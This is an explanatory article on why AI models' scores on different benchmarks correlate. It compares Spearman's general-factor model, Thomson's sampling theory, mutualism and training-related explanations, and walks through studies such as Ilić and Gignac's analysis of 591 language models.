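# Why AI abilities correlate across models: the competing explanations

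## Why scores on different AI tests rise together, and what could explain it

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, even when the tests cover subjects as different as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. These tests are called benchmarks, and each is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Psychologists found more than a century ago that people's scores on different tests also rise together, and they have never agreed on the cause. The pattern in AI models has further possible causes, because companies build the models deliberately, train them on overlapping text and decide which ones to release.

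In the invented example below, four models take three benchmarks, and each score is the percentage of tasks that the model gets right.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 85 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 75 |

A correlation measures how far the models that are above average in one column are also above average in another. The average score is 50 in mathematics and 40 in programming. Model A is 30 points below the first average and 10 below the second, and multiplying those distances gives +300. Models B, C and D give +200, +100 and +600, so the products add up to 1,200. Two columns with this much spread could produce a total of at most about 1,414. Dividing 1,200 by that maximum gives a correlation of 0.85, on a scale from −1 to 1. The match is imperfect, since B scores higher than A in mathematics but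 lower in programming. Mathematics and general knowledge also correlate at 0.85, while programming and general knowledge correlate at 0.80.

Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for a set of tests in which every pair correlates positively across test-takers. Real AI benchmarks tend to form one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank in programming therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as a second mathematics test would. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82.

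The choice of tests and models affects these correlations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of safety matters such as bias and privacy correlated weakly or negatively with tests of capability. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, so a sample spanning 2019 to 2025 produces higher correlations than one drawn from a single year.

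### What a component and a factor are

Fifteen benchmarks make 105 pairs, too many to take in one by one. Two related methods boil them down.

Principal component analysis first rescales each column of the table to have an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1, so that a hard benchmark with low scores counts as much as an easy one. It then finds the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the spread without limit. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the most spread-out sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests.

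For the invented table, the weights are 0.58, 0.57 and 0.57, so the first component is nearly a plain average of the three rescaled scores. Each of the three columns has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The first component accounts for 2.66 of that, or 89%.

A loading measures how strongly a test is tied to a component. It is usually defined as the correlation between the test and the component, which here is 0.95 for mathematics and 0.94 for the other two tests. Some authors, including Krakauer, use the word for the weights themselves. His loadings of 0.44 to 0.46 for five benchmarks are equivalent to correlations of about 0.93 to 0.98.

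Suppose an analyst reports that the first component of ten benchmarks "explains 70% of the variance". If each benchmark is scaled to a variance of 1, the total is 10 and the first component has 7 of it, so one score per model captures as much of the variance as seven unrelated benchmarks would. If all ten benchmarks were unrelated, the figure would be 10%. If all ten correlate equally, at r, the first component has a variance of 1 + 9r, and 70% corresponds to an r of about 0.67. The figure describes differences among the models in the sample, not how much of any one model's ability is general. Adding a few very weak models to the sample would usually raise it, even though the other models stayed the same.

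Published figures vary a good deal for this reason. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance (4.50 out of 5). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a wider but less complete collection of benchmarks and found that the first component explained about half the variance, though every benchmark again had a positive weight.

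Factor analysis instead divides each test's variance into a part shared with other tests and a part specific to that test, which includes measurement error. It uses the factors to reproduce only the shared part. One factor is enough for the invented table, with loadings of 0.95 for mathematics and 0.89 for each of the other tests. Multiplying two tests' loadings gives the original correlation between them: 0.95 × 0.89 is about 0.85, and 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.80. The factor accounts for 83% of the total variance, slightly less than the component did, because the component also includes some of the variance specific to each test.

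*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor was enough to describe the scores. It explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports that the general factor typically explains 40 to 50% of the variance in people, compared with 66% in its own sample of models.

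### Spearman's schoolboys and the common-cause model

Both the method and the dispute about it go back to a 1904 paper on "general intelligence" by the English psychologist Charles Spearman. He recorded the age-corrected ranks of boys at a preparatory school in four subjects, along with their ranks in music. He also played them pairs of tones and had them write down which was higher. These are the correlations he found.

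| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Boys who were good at Latin tended to be good at French, which is perhaps unsurprising, but they also tended to be better at telling two tones apart. The main correlations with pitch rest on only 22 boys who took music lessons, and Spearman had to defend his findings against much larger studies that had found little or no correlation.

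His explanation was that the activities are all "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Later writers express the idea as an equation. Let x_i be a boy's rescaled score on test i. Then

x_i = l_i g + e_i

where g is the boy's standing on the general factor, rescaled in the same way, l_i is the loading of test i, and e_i is everything peculiar to that test, luck included. The model assumes that the e terms are unrelated to g and to one another. To get the correlation between two tests, multiply their equations together and average over all the boys. The average of g² is 1, every term that contains an e averages out to zero, and what remains is

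r_ij = l_i l_j

If all the loadings are positive, all the correlations must be positive, which is the positive manifold. The equation also makes a stricter prediction about any four tests. They can be split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split the product of the two pairs' correlations should equal l_1 l_2 l_3 l_4. For classics, French, English and music, Spearman's figures give 0.83 × 0.51, 0.78 × 0.57 and 0.63 × 0.67, or 0.42, 0.44 and 0.42, which is a close fit for so few boys. Three tests, as in the invented table, don't allow this check, because one factor's three loadings can be adjusted to match the three correlations.

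The single-factor model stopped fitting when Cyril Burt and others gathered larger data sets, in which some pairs of tests correlated more than one factor allows. Psychologists came to accept narrower "group factors" as well, but they kept the general factor and the equation. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies the equation to AI benchmarks, with models in place of the boys who took the tests, and presents it alongside a baseline in which each benchmark measures a separate ability and scores on different benchmarks don't correlate.

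Spearman also knew that a third variable can create or hide a correlation. Among 36 village children, pitch discrimination and intelligence had a correlation of −0.39 after he corrected for measurement error. Age was related to both, and once he removed its influence, the correlation became +0.41. He put little weight on such a small sample, but release dates and training budgets could distort correlations between AI test scores in the same way.

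### A summary or a cause

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of g that are easy to confuse. Psychometric g is a regularity in a table of scores, and anyone can compute it from a table with a positive manifold, meaning that scores on all the tests correlate positively. Psychological g is a hypothesized single capacity in the test-takers that produces this regularity.

van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. Put a dozen cheap thermometers in many places, analyse the readings, and a single factor will appear. It stands for temperature, which really does cause the readings. An economic index also sums up many figures in one number, but there the causation runs from the figures to the index. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention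 and Intelligence*, make the same distinction for human test scores, where g may be the cause of the correlations or their consequence. They complain that their field has been mistaking statistical models for psychological theories ever since Spearman.

A better statistical fit will not settle whether a common cause explains the correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues describe a model with no common cause, in which many separate abilities each help the others to grow. When all the helping effects are equally strong, this model implies exactly the same covariances (correlations before rescaling) as a one-factor model with equal loadings, so the covariances cannot show which model is right. To decide between them, researchers need to know something about how the test-takers came to have their abilities, or have a way to change those abilities.

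Both are at least partly available for AI models. Krakauer points out that models differ from a sample of people in several ways. Developers design each model to improve on its predecessors, train it on text that overlaps heavily with what other developers use, and know which benchmarks it will face.

### How a language model comes to be

Most of the models in these studies are language models, which developers build in stages. Any of these stages could introduce a correlation between benchmark scores.

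In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network (a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) processes an enormous body of text. At each step it predicts the next word or word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more probable. Researchers usually measure progress by the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), describes the loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well a model can compress the information in text.

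Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grows with the size of the network and the amount of text. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on figures from the company. Training compute differs enormously between models, and the same compute supports whatever a model learns about algebra, Python and French history. The text has a similar effect, because a larger and cleaner collection will usually contain more of all three subjects.

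Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given an exam question, it may well produce another one. Its benchmark score therefore depends partly on whether it picks up the required answer format, and that can raise or lower its results on many tests at once.

Developers then carry out post-training, which is all later training on instructions, people's preferences between answers, and tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programs. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the algorithm makes the rewarded behavior more likely. Post-training can have a large effect on overall scores. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese press report, gives Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Their pretraining loss is almost the same, but they score 127 and 142.5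 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training. A study that looked only at pretraining compute would therefore miss part of what causes the differences between today's models.

The last possible explanation is how companies choose which models to release. A company may train many versions and publish one, and it may hold that one back until it is good at everything customers expect. Researchers can correlate scores only for the models they can access.

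### The candidate explanations

Six explanations are in play.

- Models differ in one general ability, and every benchmark draws on it to some degree.
- Models with more training compute and better data learn more of everything, so their scores rise together even where the abilities have nothing to do with one another.
- Each benchmark calls on many small skills and any two benchmarks share some of them, which is the idea behind the sampling theory that Godfrey Thomson put forward against Spearman in 1916.
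- Benchmarks share ways of asking and scoring, so a model that handles multiple-choice questions well gains on all the tests that use them (psychologists call this common method variance).
- Skills help one another to grow during training, a view known as mutualism.
- Developers work on many abilities at once because customers want them all, and release the models in which the work succeeded.

More than one of these six explanations could be true. Van der Maas and colleagues think that a general factor, sampling and mutualism may all play a part in human intelligence. Some of the six could also work through others. For example, extra compute might raise every score by raising a general ability. To work out how much each explanation contributes, it helps to ask what would happen if one ability changed and the rest of the model's history stayed the same.

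Suppose a developer trains a finished model further on mathematics alone, and its mathematics score rises by 20 points. If there is a general ability, g, the programming score would also rise in proportion to its loading on g, but only if the training raised g and not just the ability specific to mathematics. Under sampling theory, scores on programming or any other benchmark improve only to the extent that the benchmark uses the same small skills the training improved. If the model mainly learned to set out its answers in the required form, scores should rise on every test with that form, whatever the subject, and the gain should vanish when the form changes.

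Mutualism predicts that improving one ability speeds up later learning in others. A model that got better at mathematics, for example, would gain more from later training in programming. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* looked for this effect in people. It followed adolescents and young adults for about a year and a half and found that those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary.

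If compute and data fully explain the correlation, or developers' choices do, then extra training on mathematics doesn't improve programming. In either case, the two scores rose together in the past because the same budget paid for both or the same company chose to improve both, and programming will improve again when someone trains the model on programming.

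## A study of 591 language models and the case for one common ability

The idea that models differ in one general ability comes directly from Spearman. David Ilić, an independent researcher, and Gilles Gignac, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, used the methods psychologists apply to human intelligence tests to look for such an ability in language models. Their paper, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, is still the usual starting point for the view that AI models have something like g.

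On 8 March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded test scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variations on one another, so the researchers used a clustering program to drop near-identical ones. They also removed models that had since disappeared from the site. They then treated models with similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) as duplicates, which left 591 models. Looser rules, which kept 1,599 or 2,415 models, led to very similar results.

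They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people.

| Intended ability | Tests |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | HellaSwag; GSM8K; elementary mathematics (MMLU) |
| Knowledge of particular fields | Law and ethics; health; miscellaneous facts (all MMLU) |
| Reading and writing | WinoGrande; European history; US history (both histories MMLU) |
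| Quantitative knowledge | Algebra, statistics and econometrics; elementary mathematics; elementary and high-school mathematics (all MMLU) |

In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene. GSM8K consists of multi-step arithmetic word problems. In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. The other nine tests come from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

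All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73. Correlations between tests in a broad set of human ability tests average about 0.45 to 0.50.

### From four abilities to one factor

Ilić and Gignac had planned a model with two levels, in which a general factor influences the four abilities and each ability influences its own three tests. The model failed because the estimated variance left unexplained by the general factor was negative for two of the four abilities. Variance can't be negative, and a negative estimate here implies that the general factor explains more than 100% of the differences in an ability. A result like this often means that the data don't separate the abilities that the model assumes.

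They then explored the data without a fixed plan. A comparison with random numbers suggested a single factor, but one factor reproduced the correlations poorly, scoring 0.814 on a common index of fit when they wanted at least 0.95. Two factors scored 0.870, which was still too low. The two factors correlated at 0.78, which suggested something general behind both.

The model they settled on is called a bifactor model. It adds one term to Spearman's equation:

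x_i = l_i g + k_i s + e_i

Here s is a second, narrower factor, and k_i is the loading of test i on it, which is zero for all but the knowledge and reading tests. Ilić and Gignac also allowed the leftover parts of three pairs of tests to correlate: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (which correlate at 0.95), the two history tests (0.97), and two mathematics tests that the software's diagnostics had picked out. This version met three of their four criteria for fit and narrowly missed the other. The loadings on the general factor averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, and the average of their squares gives the 66% of the variance mentioned earlier. The loadings on the narrower factor averaged 0.50.

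Ilić and Gignac adjusted their statistical model until it matched the data and then judged it on the same data, so its details are less certain than its fit suggests. The larger samples overlap with the 591 language models, so they are not an independent check. The general factor is more certain than those details, because any table of correlations this high will produce one.

### What omega measures

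Suppose someone adds up each model's scores on all 12 tests, after rescaling every test to a variance of 1. Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in those totals that comes from the general factor:

ω_h = (l_1 + l_2 + … + l_n)² / (variance of the total)

In the invented table of four models, the loadings were 0.95, 0.89 and 0.89. Their sum is 2.73, which squared is 7.45. The variance of the total is the three separate variances plus twice each correlation, or 3 + 2 × (0.85 + 0.85 + 0.80) = 8.0. Omega is 7.45 divided by 8.0, or 0.93.

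Ilić and Gignac report an omega of 0.94, compared with values in the mid to high 0.80s for human test batteries. However, applying this formula to their published correlations and average loading gives only about 0.87, which is similar to the human values. Both 0.94 and 0.87 are high enough to justify ranking models by a single overall score.

Omega is much less informative about how strongly individual tests correlate, because it rises with the number of tests. If one factor explained the correlations among 12 tests, and every pair correlated at a modest 0.45, omega would be 0.91.

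### The case for a common ability

Ilić and Gignac suggest that models may have "a common underlying efficiency in processing information". This is plausible because a language model normally uses the same network for every question, so a model that is better at following a long passage or carrying a result from one step to the next should do better on many tests. They make this argument about mathematics in particular. The test of algebra, statistics and econometrics had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96, and arithmetic is often among the strongest indicators of g in people too. In their view, a model that calculates precisely and corrects its errors along the way probably has better training and design, which would also help it on other tasks.

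The individual correlations also favour a broad ability. That same mathematics test correlated at 0.86 with the health test, which covers subjects such as genetics and ageing. Its correlations with the other four mathematics tests were lower, between 0.63 and 0.80. Some of those tests are short and therefore noisier, but if models differed mainly in a separate mathematical ability, the mathematics tests should correlate more strongly with one another than with other tests. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that if mathematics benchmarks correlate no better with one another than with tests of geography or history, the correlations provide no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

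Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence, because the scores may reflect achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. Gignac and a colleague had earlier defined intelligence as the capacity to complete novel tasks, and exam questions about European history are hardly novel to a language model trained on an enormous amount of text. A model that had learned more of everything would do well on all 12 tests.

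*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* tested models on less familiar tasks, adapted from three tests that psychologists use to examine particular mental functions. The tasks were completing a pattern of shapes or symbols, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Scores correlated positively with standard benchmarks, as we would expect if models shared a common ability, although they also captured differences that the benchmarks missed. But scores depended heavily on how the task was presented. In the harder version of the box search, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it received only images and 0.99 when it also received the same information as text. People did about equally well either way. If the models have a general ability, it carries over from text to images less well than it does in people.

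### How much the choice of tests and models explains

Nine of the 12 tests come from MMLU, but the published correlations don't support the idea that the general factor is specific to MMLU. The average correlation is 0.74 between two MMLU tests and 0.71 between an MMLU test and one of the other three. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, is between two tests that both consist of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics section.

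A bigger problem is that the 12 tests overlap. The three knowledge tests correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so for comparing models they are practically one test. All 12 are verbal, with nothing on spatial ability, memory span or speed, and Ilić and Gignac accept that this probably inflates the general factor. A fairer human comparison may be the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence scales, which correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, still well below 0.73.

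Part of the remaining difference is due to reliability, the share of a test's variance that is not random error. Error weakens correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = error-free correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The tests in this study had a median reliability of 0.97, because many have hundreds or thousands of questions and fatigue doesn't affect models. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of a typical Wechsler subtest at 0.75 to 0.80. Correcting for measurement error would raise the models' average correlation from 0.73 to 0.75, assuming a reliability of 0.97, and a human correlation from 0.475 to 0.61, assuming a reliability of 0.78. The correction shrinks the gap between models and people from about 0.26 to 0.14, so reliability accounts for a little under half of it. Ilić and Gignac tried a cruder check, using only the six shortest tests,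 and found an average correlation of 0.63. They had also dropped some questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test, which makes the tests more consistent.

Scores on the history and knowledge tests had a kurtosis (a measure of a distribution's shape) between about −1.5 and −1.6. Evenly spread scores have a kurtosis of −1.2, and the value approaches −2 as the scores split into two equal clusters. The sample therefore probably contained one group of models that could do these tests and another that scored not far above guessing. Correlations as high as 0.99 may mostly reflect which group each model belonged to.

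The general factor remains despite all this, but its 66% share is probably due partly to the choice of tests and to the many related models in the sample. Scores on the factor also correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, so model size may be part of the cause.

### Why other studies found three factors or eight

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), published a year before Ilić and Gignac's study, concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". It analysed 29 models from 2020 to 2023 on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, interpreted in the paper as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance.

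The tasks Burnell and colleagues used help explain the difference. Several of the HELM tasks directly measure how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and these tasks formed the language modelling factor. Ilić and Gignac had no such tests. The models matter too, because some had been instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions) and others had not. Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). Burnell and colleagues find this unsurprising, since instruction tuning moves a model away from imitating text and towards giving useful answers.

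This is some of the best evidence against a single common ability, but the sample is small and the three-factor model fits poorly. The reasoning factor depends heavily on two versions of InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04, and together they account for more than three quarters of the variance in the reasoning scores. However, Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and again found three factors.

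The two studies' results also conflict less than their headlines suggest. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, and language modelling and reasoning correlated at 0.22. Applying Spearman's equation to these three factors as if they were tests gives loadings of about 1.00 for comprehension, 0.43 for language modelling and 0.51 for reasoning. A general factor above the three would therefore reproduce their correlations. Three correlations are too few to test the equation, so this isn't evidence that a general factor exists, but it shows that "three factors" and "one general factor" can describe the same data.

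In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) extracted eight factors from the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. They label the factors as skills, including long-document comprehension, knowledge of specialised fields and graduate-level reasoning.

| Study | Models | Tests | How the authors chose the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance between fit and simplicity | Three correlated factors |
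| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of a planned model, then of revised ones | One general and one narrower factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Thresholds for the variance explained | Eight uncorrelated factors |

Researchers can only find a narrow factor if they include several tests that depend on it, so 44 tasks allow for many more factors than 12 do. The number of factors also depends on the stopping rule. Maimon and colleagues kept factors that explained more variance than a single task would, and aimed to cover 85% of the total. They also defined their factors as uncorrelated. Analysts usually rotate such factors until each task loads mainly on one of them, which spreads whatever all the tasks share across the factors.

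The eight factors changed little when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models or any single task. With six or seven factors, some of the skills merged or vanished, and with nine or ten, the extra ones were redundant. Even so, they say they are not claiming a unique "correct" number of skills. When they used principal components instead, the results agreed well with the factors only on the strongest dimension. One broad dimension seems to appear whatever the method, but the number and identity of the smaller ones depend on the analyst's choices.

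### Predicting the scores of newer models

The pattern is still strong in the models of 2026. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering subjects from competition mathematics to web search. Only 23% of the possible scores were available, so they built a program called BenchPress to predict the rest.

BenchPress first stretches the percentage scale near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together, and rescales each benchmark. It then predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

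a + (a_m − a) + (a_b − a) + u_m1 v_b1 + u_m2 v_b2

where a is the overall average, a_m is the model's average on the tests it has taken and a_b is the benchmark's average. The two u values describe the model and the two v values describe the benchmark. The program chooses them to fit the known scores, with a penalty for large values. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the table as having two dimensions, though the formula also uses each model's average, which is already a rough measure of general ability.

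The researchers tested BenchPress by hiding half of each model's known scores and having the program predict them. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, the predicted scores put them in the right order 92% of the time.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried the harder task of predicting the scores of 27 models using only data from models released earlier. With five of a new model's scores revealed, the median error was 4.8 points, and with ten it was 2.6. Both figures make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because they count the revealed scores as predictions with no error.

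In the completed table, all 133 benchmarks had loadings of the same sign on the first component. Filling in missing scores with a two-dimensional method could itself create this pattern, so the study also checked the scores that developers and testers had reported. In those scores, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with a model's position on the first component. The second component separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search.

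Blocks of the table with no missing scores gave similar results, with two components explaining more than 90% of the variance in each. This is weaker evidence than the 90% figure suggests, because the blocks are small. One has six models and 13 benchmarks, and six models can differ along at most five dimensions.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on a common ability. For each of 43 benchmarks, they hid all the other benchmarks in the same category, so that BenchPress had to predict a mathematics score, for example, without any other mathematics scores. They detected no change in the error. BenchPress's predictions did become less accurate when they hid the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with the target, whatever their subject. So a model's scores on other subjects contain most of the information that predicts its mathematics score.

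### Why good predictions don't identify the cause

These predictions rely only on the correlations. If mathematics and programming correlate at 0.85, the best straight-line prediction for a model one standard deviation above average in mathematics is that it will be 0.85 standard deviations above average in programming. That prediction is equally accurate whether the two scores rise together because of a common ability, a larger training budget or a set of shared skills. Accurate predictions, like a good statistical fit, therefore can't show which of these is the cause.

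The cause matters when developers change how they make models, because a correlation that came from an old way of training may then weaken, making predictions based on it worse. Both recent studies found some sign of this. Maimon and colleagues fitted their factors to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of 12 newer ones. The average squared error was 0.10 for the earlier models and 0.32 to 0.42 for the newer ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that BenchPress predicted the newest third of their models less well from the oldest third than from the middle third.

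Maimon and colleagues think that the newer models have moved within the same set of skills and have not added new ones. They may be right, since any method makes larger errors on models far from those it was fitted to. But we would also expect larger errors if some of the correlations came from the training methods of a particular period. Instruction tuning shows how this could happen. A forecaster in 2021 who knew only models without it would have expected better reasoning to come with better language modelling. In the data of Burnell and colleagues, the instruction-tuned models were better at reasoning but worse at language modelling.

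## Thomson's sampling model and the skills that benchmarks share

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern of correlations can appear without an ability common to all the tests. Spearman had considered one alternative, in which tests fall into separate groups, each with its own ability. Tests would then correlate highly within a group and hardly at all across groups, which is not what he found. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, pointed out that the groups could overlap, so a test might share one ability with two other tests and a different ability with two more.

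To keep psychology out of the argument, he used dice. A throw of 145 dice stood for one boy, and each of ten imaginary tests had its own list of dice to add up. Of these dice, 109 counted towards one test only. The other 36 counted towards between two and five tests each, so no die affected more than half of the tests. Two tests rise and fall together to the extent that they share dice:

r = shared dice / √(dice in test 1 × dice in test 2)

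One pair of tests used 20 and 21 dice and had 5 in common, which gives a correlation of 5/√420, or 0.24.

Thomson compared the full table of correlations with one for ten tests that all shared the same 19 dice, a true general factor. The two tables differed by only 0.016 per correlation on average, and he reckoned that it would take more than 1,000 test-takers to tell them apart. He and his students then threw the dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's own check for a general factor. On that check a value near 1 counts as proof, and the dice scored 1.04. (A correction for sampling error allows values above 1.)

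Thomson had chosen this arrangement by hand and agreed it was not random. He claimed only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping narrower ones, and he warned readers not to conclude that general ability did not exist. He later argued that chance alone would produce the pattern.

### Random shares of many small elements

The later model has a large number, N, of independent elements, which Thomson called bonds. A bond could be a fact, a habit, a skill or anything else that helps with a task. Each bond's value has a variance of 1 across test-takers. Test i uses a random share p_i of the bonds, and a test-taker's score is the sum of their values on those bonds.

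Test i uses about p_i N elements, so its variance is about p_i N. The chance that two tests both use a given element is p_i p_j, so they share about p_i p_j N elements, and that is their covariance. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the two variances gives the expected correlation:

r_ij = p_i p_j N / √(p_i N × p_j N) = √(p_i p_j)

Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and one test uses 640 of them (a share of 0.64) and another uses 490 (a share of 0.49). The tests have about 314 elements in common. Dividing 314 by the square root of 640 × 490, which is 560, gives 0.56. This is also the square root of 0.64 × 0.49.

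Spearman's equation was r_ij = l_i l_j. The two equations are the same if each loading l_i is the square root of the share p_i. The table below adds two more tests, with shares of 0.36 and 0.25.

| | Test 2 (share 0.49) | Test 3 (share 0.36) | Test 4 (share 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (share 0.64) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.30 |

A factor analyst would find one factor in this table, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The table also passes the stricter check on sets of four tests, because 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168.

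These are expected values, and the actual overlap between two tests varies by chance. For the first pair, the correlation would typically be within about 0.04 of 0.56 with 100 elements, and within about 0.014 with 1,000. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a set of research notes by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, gives the general result that the sampling model can match a factor model's correlations as closely as anyone likes, so we can't use correlations to decide between the two.

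### Is this a rival to g or another description of it?

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived the theory in modern statistical form. They showed that it accounted for the existing human data as well as Spearman's model, and that knowledge of the brain didn't favour either. In a follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) explained how to fit the model to real scores. They found that the two models remain statistically indistinguishable but imply very different things about how the brain works.

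Some psychologists think even that difference is smaller than it looks. Let G be the sum of all N elements for a test-taker. The correlation between test i and G is p_i N / √(p_i N × N), or √p_i, which is the test's loading. Among test-takers with the same G, the expected correlation between any two tests is zero. So G does everything Spearman wanted g to do. Cyril Burt made this objection in 1940, and Deary, Cox and Ritchie (2016), in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, quote him with approval: "A bushel of wheat is still a bushel", whether we call it corn or count the grains. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, agrees, and adds that Thomson never explained why one test uses a larger share of the elements than another. Thomson assumed these shares, which do the same job as Spearman's loadings.

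Thomson replied that he was claiming more than that g has parts. He thought that the causes behind a factor form "an inextricable tangle" and that no single thing in the mind corresponds to the factor. On this view, extra training in mathematics would help with programming only through the elements that the two share. If the training improved 100 of the elements that a mathematics test uses, a programming test that uses 49% of all elements should gain from about 49 of them.

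Van der Maas and colleagues point out that under sampling theory the positive manifold is an artefact of measurement, because it would disappear if testers could build tests that each measured a single element. Under Spearman's theory, even very pure tests would correlate, so long as each drew on g. Nobody has built tests that pure, so this difference between the theories is hard to check in people.

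Shalizi suggests looking at the shape of the scores rather than their correlations. If one factor determined the expected scores on 12 tests, those scores would all lie along a straight line in a 12-dimensional space, and only noise would move test-takers off it. Under the sampling model, the expected scores need not lie on a line when there are more elements than tests. AI models would be good subjects for this check because their scores contain little random error. In the study of 591 language models, the general factor left about a third of the variance unexplained, while random error typically accounted for only about 3%. This rules out a model in which everything besides g is noise, but not Spearman's, which also gave each test a real ability of its own that would move scores off the line.

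### Older objections to sampling

Spearman objected that the theory leaves no room for people to differ in intelligence, because with a huge number of independent elements, everyone's strengths and weaknesses would average out. Thomson answered that people might have different numbers of elements, or elements of different quality. Tredoux dismisses this as hand-waving, but *Measuring mental capacity* builds the idea into the model and uses the number of elements to measure a person's overall capacity. But if some people have more elements of every kind, their total capacity looks even more like a general ability.

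Van der Maas and colleagues summarise three further objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should use few elements. Some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards, which are obviously related tasks, correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes destroys one particular ability, although under the theory we would expect a general decline. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence for these claims is robust. The brain damage objection also applies mainly to a completely unstructured mind. Thomson wrote in 1939 that "the mind has hardly any structure", but elsewhere he allowed that education organises the elements into clusters, and damage to one cluster could have quite specific effects.

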